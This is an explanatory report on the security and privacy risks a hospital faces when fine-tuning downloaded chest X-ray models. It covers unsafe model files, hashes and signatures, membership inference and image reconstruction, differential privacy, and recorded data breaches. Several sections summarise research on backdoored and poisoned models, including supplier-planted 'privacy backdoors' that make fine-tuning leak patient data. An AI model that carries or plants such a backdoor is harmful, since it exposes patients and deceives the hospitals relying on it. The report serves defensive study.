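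A successful restricted load shows that the file referenced nothing outside the allowed list, but other parts of the software may still load files without that restriction. In 2025, MONAI's programmers applied the restriction to one loader but missed others. SecureLayer7 notes that they missed the image reader during the same kind of clean-up.

If the only available copy is an unrestricted pickle, the hospital can open it on an isolated machine with no patient data, saved passwords or network connection. This limits what malicious code in the file can reach, but does not show that the file is safe. The data scientist can save the weights there in safetensors format, copy only the new file to the training workstation and wipe the isolated machine. Malicious code might alter the weights during the conversion, but whoever made the file could already have chosen any weights.

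None of these measures affects a planted trigger, which is stored in the weights as ordinary numbers. A backdoored chest X-ray model converted to safetensors gives the same answers as before.

### What a hash or signature establishes

The digital fingerprint the hospital should have recorded for "chest_final" is a hash, a short code calculated from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. If the hospital's copy has the same hash as the publisher's, the two files can be treated as identical.

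The check depends on where the publisher's hash came from, because someone who breaks into a download page and replaces the model can also replace the hash beside it. Getting the hash from a separate source helps, as does keeping a record of the hash from an earlier download. One of the newer MONAI flaws on vuln.today's list lets an attacker positioned between the user and the server tamper with pre-trained weights during the download. Comparing the file with a trusted SHA-256 hash before loading it would expose the change.

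The copy of MONAI 1.6.0 on the research archive Zenodo (MONAI, 2026) has a hash made with MD5, an older method. Hospitals can use the hash to detect a damaged download. But people can now construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest publisher could show reviewers a harmless file and give hospitals a harmful one. Making a new file that matches the hash of somebody else's existing file is much harder.

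A cryptographic signature links a model's files to the holder of a secret key. The publisher lists the files and their hashes, then signs the list with that key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid result shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact list and that the files have not changed since. The hospital still has to check whose key it is, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model with their own key. Anyone who steals the publisher's key can also sign as the publisher.

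A hospital that required a signature from MedCLIP's developers would reject the altered copy in the attack by Jin and colleagues, but no signature would detect BadBone. A signature also does not show that the training labels were right, that the developers had permission to use the X-rays or that the model works on elderly patients.

MONAI 1.5.2 is a less sinister example. A signature on that release would have correctly shown that it came from the project and that nobody had altered it, but the release still contained the Auto3DSeg flaw that the project believed it had fixed.

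Fine-tuning all the weights produces a new file that the original signature does not cover. The hospital would need to record a hash for each of its thirty versions, and ideally sign the one it installs so the server can reject any other. With LoRA, the base model keeps its original signature and the hospital has to sign only the adapter, but the server must check both files.

### What an inventory can tell a hospital

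A bill of materials, which American regulators require for many connected medical devices, helps most after someone discovers a flaw. When the MONAI advisories appeared in September 2025, a hospital with an accurate inventory could have searched for "MONAI 1.5.0 or earlier" and found every affected workstation and product. Without an inventory, staff would have had to ask each supplier and check each research computer.

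An inventory shows what its author or a scanning program recorded, but not whether the list is complete. A supplier might list MONAI but leave out a model file that a contractor downloaded by hand. A dataset entry might give only a name, which can reveal little about the contents, as the copies on Kaggle show. If the inventory also included a hash for each model and a list of the training images, a hospital could check more of the entries itself.

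Search results also depend on accurate advisories. A scanner that relied on the announcement about version 1.5.2 would have wrongly marked the Auto3DSeg flaw as fixed for months. A search for MONAI might miss MONAI Label, which has its own name and version numbers. An inventory also does not show whether the hospital uses the vulnerable part. Kodem, which sells software to check this, points out that a flawed component may be installed but never run.

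Nobody seems to have counted how many publishers of medical models use these measures. Hashes are the easiest to find, since Hugging Face automatically displays a SHA-256 hash for large files. NVIDIA began signing its own models in the NGC catalogue in 2025, using an open standard for model signatures. A university group that uploads a chest model alongside a paper has less reason to manage signing keys than a large technology company like NVIDIA.

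The example hospital can therefore expect to find a hash for most models and a signature for some, but it may have to write the inventory itself. For one downloaded model, the inventory could be a single page listing the source, version, hash, toolkit version and date, which the data scientist could fill in before opening the file.

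## Whether patient data can be recovered from the adapted model

Fine-tuning adjusts a downloaded model's weights to fit the hospital's own films, and the new weights may hold information about the patients in those films. Deleting the export folder would not remove that information from the model.

Membership inference means working out from a model whether its training data included a given person. Reconstruction means recovering a training image, or something close to it. Re-identification means working out whose film it is with the name removed. An attacker can do this without the hospital's model, but re-identification also matters for reconstruction because a recovered film has no name on it.

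What an attacker can learn depends on their access. With query access alone, they can only send the model a film and get scores back. An attacker who holds the weights can also examine them directly, and can query the model as often as they like without appearing in any log. At the example hospital, anyone who can read the folder with the thirty saved versions has access to the weights, as does the departed data scientist if they kept a copy. A hospital that publishes its model gives everyone the weights.

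### Recognising a patient by the ribs

Removing the name from a chest film does not make it anonymous. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to judge whether two chest films show the same person. They used the NIH's public films of 30,805 patients. The network was right on 95.6% of 100,000 test pairs, half of them from the same patient, with an AUC of 0.994. It also worked on collections it had not trained on, with an AUC of 0.987 on CheXpert films and 0.976 on films of COVID-19 patients.

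The network relied mostly on the shape of the ribs and lungs, which changes slowly. One version recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New disease on the later film made almost no difference.

The attacker needs an X-ray and must already know whose it is. Most strangers wouldn't have one, but a former partner with a disc of the person's old X-rays would. The attacker could then search a leaked or public dataset for that person's other X-rays and read the diagnoses attached to them.

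Deciding separately whether each pair of films comes from the same patient would produce many false matches. The best network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people, so comparing one film with the example hospital's 20,000 would wrongly match it to about 350 films of other people. Ranking the films by similarity works much better. The top-ranked film belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time on the NIH films and up to 94.4% of the time on outside data. Those rates apply when the dataset contains another film of the patient, and a real attacker may not know whether it does.

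Scrambling hospital numbers and blacking out text, as I-MED did, doesn't change the ribs in the image, which could still help identify a patient. The example hospital should therefore protect its exported films about as carefully as the originals in the PACS.

### Finding out who was in the training set

Models tend to be slightly more confident about films they trained on than about new ones. Suppose a model gives a film a 93% chance of pneumonia, while similar models that never trained on that film give it about 80%. The difference suggests that the film was in the first model's training set. To make this comparison, an attacker needs the film, the model's score for it, and at least one other model.

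*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on medical models. The researchers first attacked two public chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The attack used a third public model for comparison and needed only ordinary computer hardware. On 25,000 films from each dataset, it had an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

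These scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals. Each model's training films all came from one hospital, and the films it had not been trained on all came from another. Zech and colleagues had shown that networks can easily tell which hospital a film came from. A real attacker could benefit from the same differences, though.

An average also says little about any one patient. To measure individual risk, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets, giving each model a random half of the patients. For every record, they compared the scores from models that had trained on it with the scores from models that had not. They converted the scores to a scale on which they roughly follow a bell curve, then calculated the attack's AUC for that record:

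AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for the other models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the standard deviations are equal and the means are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the AUC is 0.53, which is close to guessing. If the means are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.98. A patient's risk is the highest AUC for any of their records, since identifying one record is enough.

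In all seven datasets, the attack did little better than guessing overall but succeeded almost every time against a few patients. Larger models exposed more patients. On a collection of skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 against about one patient in ten when the model was a large network pre-trained on 14 million everyday images, and against none when it was a small network. Risk also rose with model size on CheXpert chest X-rays, although the attack was generally less successful there.

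Dataset size may explain some of that difference. The skin collection has 16,523 images, while CheXpert has more than 224,000. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks based on a fine-tuned model's scores weaken as the training set grows. The example hospital's set of 20,000 films is closer in size to the skin collection than to CheXpert.

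Patients from small groups tended to be more exposed. In a mammography dataset, images with suspected cancer were among the most vulnerable 1% of records almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the models had learned only to estimate breast density. In a set of emergency department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, were among the most vulnerable 1% more than twice as often as expected.

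The harm from learning that a patient's film was in the training set depends on whose films the hospital used. If the example hospital trains on films from all kinds of patients, membership reveals only that the patient had a chest X-ray there, which anyone who holds the film probably knows already. If it trains only on patients from its tuberculosis clinic, membership reveals a diagnosis.

Researchers use membership inference as a general measure of leakage because its success rate limits how well other attacks can do, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains. An attacker who cannot tell whether an X-ray was in the training set cannot have reconstructed it from the model either.

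### Getting images back

Image generators leak the most, because their normal output is an image. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, on 10,000 public X-rays. They then generated 10,000 new images and used another network to search them for copies of the patients' X-rays. It classed 54.5% of the new images as copies, and 32.6% of the training X-rays had been copied at least once. An attacker needs only the generator's output to obtain these copies, but would also need a named X-ray for comparison to identify a patient.

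Images that were flipped, rotated or slightly different in contrast also counted as copies. A person checked 100 pairs and found that the software had detected 83% of the copies and wrongly flagged 6% of the other images. The 54.5% rate is therefore an estimate, but the output could not be treated as anonymous even if the true rate were half that.

Dar and colleagues found less copying when they used more training images, a smaller model or randomly altered versions of the images, and more copying when they trained the model for too long. A generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator, produced almost no copies, but radiologists rated its images lower. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) had already found that diffusion models memorised chest X-rays more than a GAN did, especially when the training set was small.

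Careless text cleaning can worsen leakage from image generators that take a written description as input. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (Dutt, 2025) found that the descriptions in MIMIC-CXR that contributed most to memorisation were those containing markers inserted to hide personal information. The example hospital could have the same problem if it replaced names in its reports with such markers and then trained a generator on them.

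Cuocolo's warning about image generators is therefore well supported, but a chest X-ray classifier returns only a score for each finding. A model with 18 labels returns 18 numbers, while even a small film of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 pixel values. Someone who can only query the classifier learns very little about any one training image from each query.

Someone who holds the weights has more information for recovering patient data. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes an attack on a small classifier trained on fixed embeddings from a pre-trained model. The attacker first uses the classifier's weights to estimate the embeddings it was trained on, then uses the pre-trained model to turn those embeddings back into images. How well this would work on a classifier trained on thousands of chest films is an open question.

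The second step is a problem even if the first one fails, because the example hospital may keep a store of embeddings, and a thief who took it would already have what the first step is meant to recover. The hospital should restrict access to embeddings as it does to films, even though they look like meaningless lists of numbers.

### When the supplier prepares the model to leak

The discussion so far applies to a pre-trained model that nobody has tampered with. A malicious supplier could alter the model's weights so that the hospital's fine-tuning stores more information about patients in the model than it normally would.

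Ordinary training mixes the influence of many films into each weight, which makes any single film hard to recover. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pre-trained models so that small parts of the network each tended to store one training example and then stop changing, while the rest kept learning normally. An attacker who obtained the weights after fine-tuning could read the stored examples back. Unlike a backdoor that changes diagnoses, this one takes effect during training and needs no trigger on a patient's film.

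Researchers recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from image and text models. The pictures recovered from a vision transformer, a type of network that many foundation models use, were grey and slightly uneven but recognisable. Altering the model had reduced its accuracy, but it still classified 83% of test images correctly.

An attacker who could only query the model could do less. Feng and Tramèr could determine with certainty whether a particular example was in the fine-tuning data if they had prepared the model for that example beforehand. They also recovered a whole training image with fewer than 10,000 queries, but only from a much simpler network.

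The experiments used everyday photographs and adjusted every weight. LoRA was left for later work. The method works most reliably when a model chooses among many categories. A model that sorts chest films into urgent and non-urgent has only two, so it might store fewer films intact.

The supplier also has to get the weights back. If the example hospital keeps the fine-tuned model on its own server, a supplier with no other access can't read the data stored in the weights. If the hospital uploads the model to a public library, the supplier can download it. A company that fine-tunes models on its own computers, as HOPPR does, would gain little from this attack because its customers already send it the films.

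Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), describes an attack that requires less access. The researchers altered pre-trained models so that membership inference worked significantly better after fine-tuning, even for an attacker who could only query the model. They tested language models and CLIP, the general image-and-text model whose design many medical models follow.

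*PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on language models in which the attacker prepares the starting model so that it will memorise more of the new data during fine-tuning. One test used text from PubMed, a database of medical research. With a limit of one false alarm per 10,000 texts from outside the training set, the attack identified 0.52% of the training texts when the starting model was ordinary and 68.33% when it was a prepared one. The attack worked with several fine-tuning methods, so a hospital should not assume that LoRA would prevent it.

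The highest extraction rate also comes from language models. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker publishes a language model and can later query a version that a customer has fine-tuned on private data. The researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word under practical conditions, and up to 94.9% under ideal ones. None of the defences they tried worked well.

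The percentage reported in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* does not apply to an image classifier. The attack recovers queries from the training data, not images. It also depends on the model producing text, since a supplier can train a language model in advance to repeat text it later learns from. A classifier returns only scores, so it cannot repeat its training data in this way.

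Report generators are more similar than classifiers to the models this attack targets, because they contain a language model. A training query for CXRReportGen could include the reason for the examination, such as "HIV positive, persistent cough". Nobody appears to have tried this attack on a chest X-ray report generator, but a hospital that fine-tunes one has more reason to worry about the supplier than a hospital that fine-tunes a classifier.

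Leakage can also affect the supplier's patients. In *TMI! Finetuned Models Spill Secrets from Pretraining*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues queried fine-tuned models and could infer which examples had been in the pre-training data. A hospital that shares its adapted model may therefore reveal something about people it has never treated.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

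Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε protects more. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, usually about one divided by the number of records.

To limit how much the model reveals about any one film, the training software calculates separately how each film would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds up the changes, and adds random noise before updating the model. An unusual film then cannot change the model much, and the noise hides much of the change it does make. A hospital has to do this during training and cannot add the protection to a finished model.

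The formula limits how certain an attacker can become that a film was in the training set. Suppose the attacker starts out 50% certain, or at odds of 1 to 1. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's certainty can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. At ε = 8 it is 2,981 / 2,982, or about 99.97%, so the formula alone guarantees very little privacy.

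Those percentages are upper limits, and ordinary attacks usually fall well short of them. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives a more reassuring interpretation of ε = 8. If an attacker knows that one of 18 equally likely people was in the training data, they cannot identify that person more than half the time. This limit is tighter because it applies to one training method, while the general formula covers all of them.

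That reassurance depends on trusting the pre-trained model. Feng and Tramèr showed that altered weights can bring actual leakage close to the theoretical maximum, and concluded that loose privacy budgets, such as ε above 8, are unsafe when the supplier is untrusted. A hospital that does not know where its base model came from would need a stricter privacy budget, which would further reduce accuracy.

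The guarantee usually covers one film, but a patient may have several. In the worst case, the budgets for a patient's films add up, so for someone with four films, ε = 1 per film becomes ε = 4, and the 73% limit rises to about 98%. Knolle and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. Differential privacy reduced the risk for all patients, but at ε = 1 the attack's success rate for some of them exceeded the limit for a single record. They recommend calculating the guarantee for each patient rather than for each film.

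### What it costs in accuracy

Several groups have measured the loss of accuracy on chest X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Private, fair and accurate*, used 193,311 films from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, and a network pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR. Berrada and colleagues took a network pre-trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

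*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It covers several starting points and uses 591,884 films from five datasets. The table includes its results for VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset with 12,000 training films, because that dataset is the closest in size to the example hospital's collection.

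| Films | Pre-trained on | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε of about 8 or 9 | AUC at ε of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen | Chest X-rays | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
| CheXpert | Photographs | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Photographs | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |
| VinDr-CXR | Chest X-rays | 0.943 | 0.912 | 0.905 |
| VinDr-CXR | Photographs | 0.885 | 0.764 | 0.594 |

The rows have different findings and test films, and the strictest Aachen budget was 0.29, so the meaningful comparisons are within each row. The two VinDr-CXR rows show how much the starting model matters. A model already trained on chest X-rays needs only small changes, so the noise harms its performance less. The model pre-trained on photographs performed only slightly better than guessing.

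Berrada and colleagues got much better results with a model pre-trained on photographs, but they used 14 million photographs, very large batches of X-rays and careful tuning, which few hospitals could match. LoRA is more practical. On VinDr-CXR at the strictest privacy budget, it raised the AUC of the model pre-trained on chest X-rays from 0.905 to 0.925, recovering about half of the AUC lost to the privacy protection.

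Patients whose X-rays were used to train the starting model may also need protection. When the 2026 team also used differential privacy in pre-training, average AUC across the five datasets fell from 0.821 to 0.772 at the strictest privacy budget. Most public chest X-ray models have no differential privacy guarantee for the X-rays their developers used.

Noise could hurt small groups most, because the model has fewer examples of them to learn from. The evidence on chest films is mixed. Berrada and colleagues found that gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were no worse overall with privacy than without it. The Aachen study found that privacy largely did not widen the gaps by age or sex, although the model was less accurate for older patients with or without it. A wider review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), concluded that privacy can widen such gaps unless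 developers take steps to prevent this.

In the 2026 results, the worst-served group lost only slightly more AUC than the average when the starting model was a good one. For the model pre-trained on chest X-rays, the strictest privacy budget lowered average AUC by 0.051 and the worst-served group's AUC by 0.059. For the model pre-trained on photographs, the worst-served group's AUC fell by 0.177 to 0.613. This group was usually patients aged 70 or over. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could not check race because their dataset lists did not record it.

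Rare findings could be a bigger problem for the example hospital. The 2026 study tested four diseases and the label "no finding", but not collapsed lung, which appears in only about 200 of the hospital's 20,000 films. Membership inference also tends to expose unusual films like these. The hospital would need to measure detection of collapsed lungs separately before accepting a privacy setting that looks harmless on average.

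### Keeping the films on site

Hospitals and companies often say that patients are protected if the X-rays stay in the hospital and only the model leaves. Federated learning, which Kelly favours, relies on this idea because hospitals exchange only changes to the model's weights.

Keeping films on site prevents one serious harm, because no other organisation has a copy of the archive to lose. But the changes that training makes to the model's weights can reveal information about the films used. RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks* cites recent studies showing that attackers can use these changes to infer or reconstruct training data. In the same article, the radiologist Michail Klontzas cautions colleagues against seeing federated learning or differential privacy as a cure-all.

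Encrypting the updates would not solve the whole problem. Membership inference works on the finished model, regardless of where the films were kept during training, so federated learning gives no protection against it, as Knolle and colleagues point out.

The claim that patient data cannot be recovered from an adapted model is closest to the truth for an ordinary classifier that starts from a trusted model, trains on many varied patients and can be used only through an interface. Even then, a few patients may be much more exposed than the average suggests. The claim is wrong for an image generator that reproduces its training films, and it is unsafe to rely on when the base model came from an unknown supplier and the hospital publishes the adapted weights.

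An attacker already inside the example hospital's systems would find it easier to copy the films than to extract them from a model. The model becomes a more attractive target once the films are gone or out of reach. The hospital should therefore protect its thirty saved versions of the model as patient data and delete those it does not need. If a neighbouring hospital wants to use the model, the example hospital could offer access through an interface and keep the weights. If it has to send the weights, it could first retrain the model with differential privacy, starting from a documented chest X-ray model.

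## Recorded failures to control imaging data

Hospitals and radiology groups have mostly reported simple failures, in which someone put patient data into an AI tool without permission or an outsider got into an employee's mailbox. The table sorts recent cases by what failed.

| What failed | Cases | AI tool involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the data | Weill Cornell's radiology research, Johns Hopkins Bayview, Loma Linda, two psychiatric facilities in Washington State | Yes |
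| Excess access | A former Weill Cornell employee | No |
| Exposed systems | Triad Radiology, Associated Radiologists of the Finger Lakes, image servers open to the internet | No |
| A supplier | A company working for Lumexa Imaging, faults in three image viewing or storage products | No |
| The model itself | None of these cases | |

### Patient data in AI tools

On 5 November 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, an academic medical institution in New York, published a notice about the improper use of patient data in radiology research. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that Weill Cornell found out on 6 September and immediately began an investigation. It learned that people it did not name had entered information from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and Weill Cornell Imaging at NewYork-Presbyterian into AI tools for machine-learning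 processing. The patients had not given permission, and the work broke the institution's privacy policies.

Weill Cornell staff entered the data between 10 and 20 June, according to *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article that relays reporting by the HIPAA Journal. Weill Cornell therefore discovered the entries 78 days after the last one and published its notice 60 days later.

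The data included medical record numbers, radiology accession numbers (which the hospital uses to identify examinations), dates and times of service, and the names of facilities and healthcare providers. It also included related clinical information, such as diagnoses, treatment plans and past procedures. It did not include patients' names, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers or financial details.

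These records would be hard for a stranger to link to people but easy for someone with a login to the hospital's PACS, because an accession number normally leads to the examination and the patient's name. The numbers work like the linking table at the example hospital, with the PACS supplying the patients' identities. Researchers who don't need to trace a result back to a patient could delete both numbers before using the data.

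Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and gave staff more training. It said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people had obtained the information or that anyone had misused it. A hospital that requests deletion still has to rely on whoever runs the tool to carry it out. I-MED, by contrast, had a contract restricting what Annalise.ai could do with its data.

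Neither Stempniak nor 葉 mentions fine-tuning a chest X-ray model or lists X-ray images among the data. The case is closest to the step in which the example hospital sends its radiology reports to another company's language model to get labels, and a hospital could make the same mistake without training a model.

Loma Linda University Health in California had a similar problem during a study. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* (2026) reports that someone accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform on 25 May. The file may have contained medical record numbers, dates of birth and limited information about orthopaedic care. Loma Linda asked the platform to delete it and began reviewing its policies and training. The ethics board had approved the study, but its approval could not prevent someone from choosing the wrong file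 or website.

The largest of these cases involved 3,182 patients at Johns Hopkins. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the upload led to an investigation and offers of credit monitoring. Redacción Médica's *Ojo con lo que subes a la IA* (2026) places the incident at Johns Hopkins Bayview and adds that the employee shared both personal and clinical information. Neither account connects the upload with medical imaging, so the case is evidence of how patient data leaves a hospital, but not of X-ray misuse in particular.

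Small incidents can involve more sensitive data. At Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, a psychiatric facility in Washington State, an employee repeatedly uploaded patient data, including names, diagnoses and medication, to a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries. 葉 reports that the state wrote to the families of 12 patients, and that a similar incident at Western State Hospital involved four more. The facilities told the employees to delete their uploads and then their accounts. An employer cannot easily check or delete the data in an employee's personal account.

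葉 also cites HIPAA Journal survey figures showing that about 40% of hospital staff said they had found colleagues using unauthorised AI tools, and 20% admitted using them themselves. The first figure is a poor guide to how many people use the tools, since a whole department may have noticed the same colleague. The second probably misses people who would not admit it. Both include harmless uses, such as drafting a rota, so neither measures how often patient data leaves a hospital.

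The employees in these cases probably had a legitimate reason to see most of the data they uploaded, so closing old accounts or limiting folder access would not have stopped them. A hospital has to control where data can go as well as who can read it. It could block uploads to outside AI services from the computers that hold exported films and reports. It would also need to offer staff an approved tool that meets the same need, or they would have a reason to get around the block.

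### Breaches that needed no AI

Weill Cornell had disclosed a different breach eight months earlier. UpGuard's *Weill Cornell Medicine Identifies Insider Breach* (2026) reports that a former employee viewed the electronic records of 516 patients for reasons unrelated to work. The records showed names, contact details and reasons for medical visits. Weill Cornell said the person did not see clinical data, Social Security numbers or financial details, although the reason for a visit can reveal a lot about someone's health.

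UpGuard does not say clearly whether the person still worked at Weill Cornell when they opened the records. If they did, either their account let them see patients they had no reason to look up, or nobody monitored its use closely enough. If they had already left, somebody failed to close the account. The example hospital has this last problem with its export account, and a stricter rule about which patients a doctor may look up would not fix it.

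In one of the two Weill Cornell breaches, a former employee could immediately identify and contact 516 patients. The radiology data in the other breach contained more detail about illness but no names, so a thief would have needed other information to use it against anyone. Ranking breaches only by whether they involved AI would miss this difference.

Triad Radiology Associates, a group in North Carolina, had a larger breach that also involved no AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Triad Radiology data breach affects more than 11K patients*, an outsider had access to an employee's email account from 11 to 30 July 2025. The intruder may have obtained the names and Social Security numbers of 11,011 patients, along with bank, medical or insurance information for some of them. Triad found no evidence of fraud but offered a year of credit monitoring.

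Triad noticed suspicious activity on 30 July, but its review of the account lasted until 10 December. The federal health department recorded the breach on 6 February 2026, more than six months after Triad noticed the activity. Reviewing a mailbox is slow because staff have to go through messages and attachments to find out whose information they contain. The example hospital would face the same work if its data scientist had emailed spreadsheets of reports to colleagues.

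The table lists this case under exposed systems because an outsider got in, but it also fits under excess access. An employee who had finished with those documents had no need to keep them in a mailbox. If Triad had deleted old attachments or moved them to a system with tighter controls, the intruder would have found less.

Associated Radiologists of the Finger Lakes, in New York State, detected an intruder sooner. Teiss' *Radiology network in New York investigates unauthorized access to patient data* reports that someone had access to part of the group's computer network from 28 to 30 October 2025, and that the group noticed on 30 October. The intruder may still have viewed or copied files containing patient information, since two days is enough time to copy many files.

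A hospital can also lose control of data through a company that it did not hire and whose network it cannot secure. The radiology practice Radiology Ltd. buys administrative services from Lumexa Imaging, which hired another company for nonclinical support and gave it some patients' information. On 9 April 2026, that company told Lumexa about suspicious activity in its own network, according to Radiology Ltd.'s *Vendor Data Privacy Incident Notice* to patients.

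An AI project can easily create a similar chain. The example hospital might hire one company to label its reports, and that company might rent computers from a second and use a language model from a third. Before sending any data, the hospital would want a list of every company that will hold it and a date by which each must delete it.

### Image servers open to the internet

Some hospitals and clinics leave their image servers open to connections from anywhere on the internet. Before two computers exchange DICOM images, they use a handshake to agree on what they will send. Keeping the server on a private network is safest because strangers cannot begin a handshake. A server that is reachable from the internet may still refuse unknown computers, but if it accepts them and has no further protection, a stranger may be able to search it by patient name and download images.

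AuntMinnie's *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem* describes how Pianykh and other researchers used a cluster of rented computers to scan all 4 billion or so ordinary internet addresses for image servers in 12 hours. They compared results from 2014 and 2016, and separately recorded which servers accepted a handshake from outside. Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, counted DICOM servers on the internet and looked at where they were hosted. Censys' *State of Internet of Healthcare Things* (2024) covers many kinds of healthcare systems.

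*A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by Huq and Alves, gives the most useful recent worldwide count. It uses data from Shodan, a search engine that continually scans the internet for connected devices. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) covers only British systems and uses the company's own scanning project and the default DICOM port, 104.

| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
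| 2014, in AuntMinnie | Unprotected DICOM addresses worldwide | 2,774, of which 719 accepted outside handshakes |
| 2016, in AuntMinnie | The same | 2,773, of which 804 accepted outside handshakes |
| Yazdanmehr | DICOM servers on the internet | 3,806 |
| Censys | DICOM servers among 14,004 healthcare addresses | 36%, or about 5,000 |
| Huq and Alves | DICOM servers directly reachable from the internet in over 100 countries | 3,627 |
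| Rapid7 | UK systems that answered on port 104 | More than 30 |

Only the first two numbers come from the same method, so these numbers do not show a trend. Between those two scans, the number of unprotected addresses hardly changed, but 85 more addresses accepted outside handshakes. The later drop from about 5,000 to 3,627 may only reflect different scanners and definitions.

Some of the 3,627 servers are probably fake. Security researchers set up decoys, called honeypots, that behave like badly protected systems to watch attackers. In one internet-wide scan, removing honeypots and other false signals cut the apparent number of exposed DICOM services by 39%. If the same share of these servers were false, about 2,200 real ones would remain. This estimate is rough because the proportion of decoys depends on the scanning method.

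Scans can also miss real servers, because a hospital may run DICOM on a port the researchers did not check or disconnect the server on the day of the scan. No one can calculate what share of all image servers is exposed because, as Pianykh pointed out, the number protected by firewalls is unknown.

Rapid7 checked only that the British systems responded and did not try to open patient records, so some of the systems may have blocked access to those records. This was the right way to do the research, but it leaves the number of exposed patients unknown. Huq and Alves describe the servers in their count as exposing patient data from hundreds of organisations. They found that hardly any used the security features built into DICOM.

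Small organisations may account for much of the problem. Yazdanmehr found that more than 73% of the servers were in the cloud or on DSL, which is common in homes and small offices. Small imaging centres move their images to the cloud because the rest of the industry does, but they may have no one who can set up the network safely.

A research project can create the same exposure inside a large hospital. Orthanc is a free DICOM server that a data scientist could install in an afternoon to hold exported X-rays. SecurityWeek reports that versions before 1.5.8 did not require a login by default when someone turned on remote access. Souvik Kandar of the security company MicroSec, one of the researchers credited with reporting the flaw, had seen 615 Orthanc servers exposed to the internet and warned that an attacker could change patient data or delete X-rays.

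If the example hospital kept its 20,000 films on such a server, a stranger could copy them. The stranger might also alter them before fine-tuning, which would poison the training data. The hospital could test for this by trying to connect to each of its servers from a computer outside its network. It should include machines that researchers set up themselves, since the IT department may not know about them.

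### Faults in image archives and viewers

A fault in a PACS can put images at risk even when the hospital has set the system up correctly. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued a Class 2 recall of Intelerad's IntelePACS in November 2026. Class 2, the middle of the FDA's three categories, covers products that may cause temporary harm or have a small chance of causing serious harm. Such a recall often means a correction, and hospitals can keep using the product.

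An attacker could use the flaw to take over an administrator's session, then change or delete studies and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it prepared a fix. Yesil reports no attacks. The article is a brief secondhand account by a doctor who runs a health AI website, and it does not list the affected versions. A hospital that uses IntelePACS should get that list from the FDA's record or from Intelerad.

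An intruder with administrator rights in a PACS could delete an urgent film before the hospital's chest X-ray model scored it, or change films that the hospital was about to export for training. Neither action requires altering the model, so its hash would stay the same.

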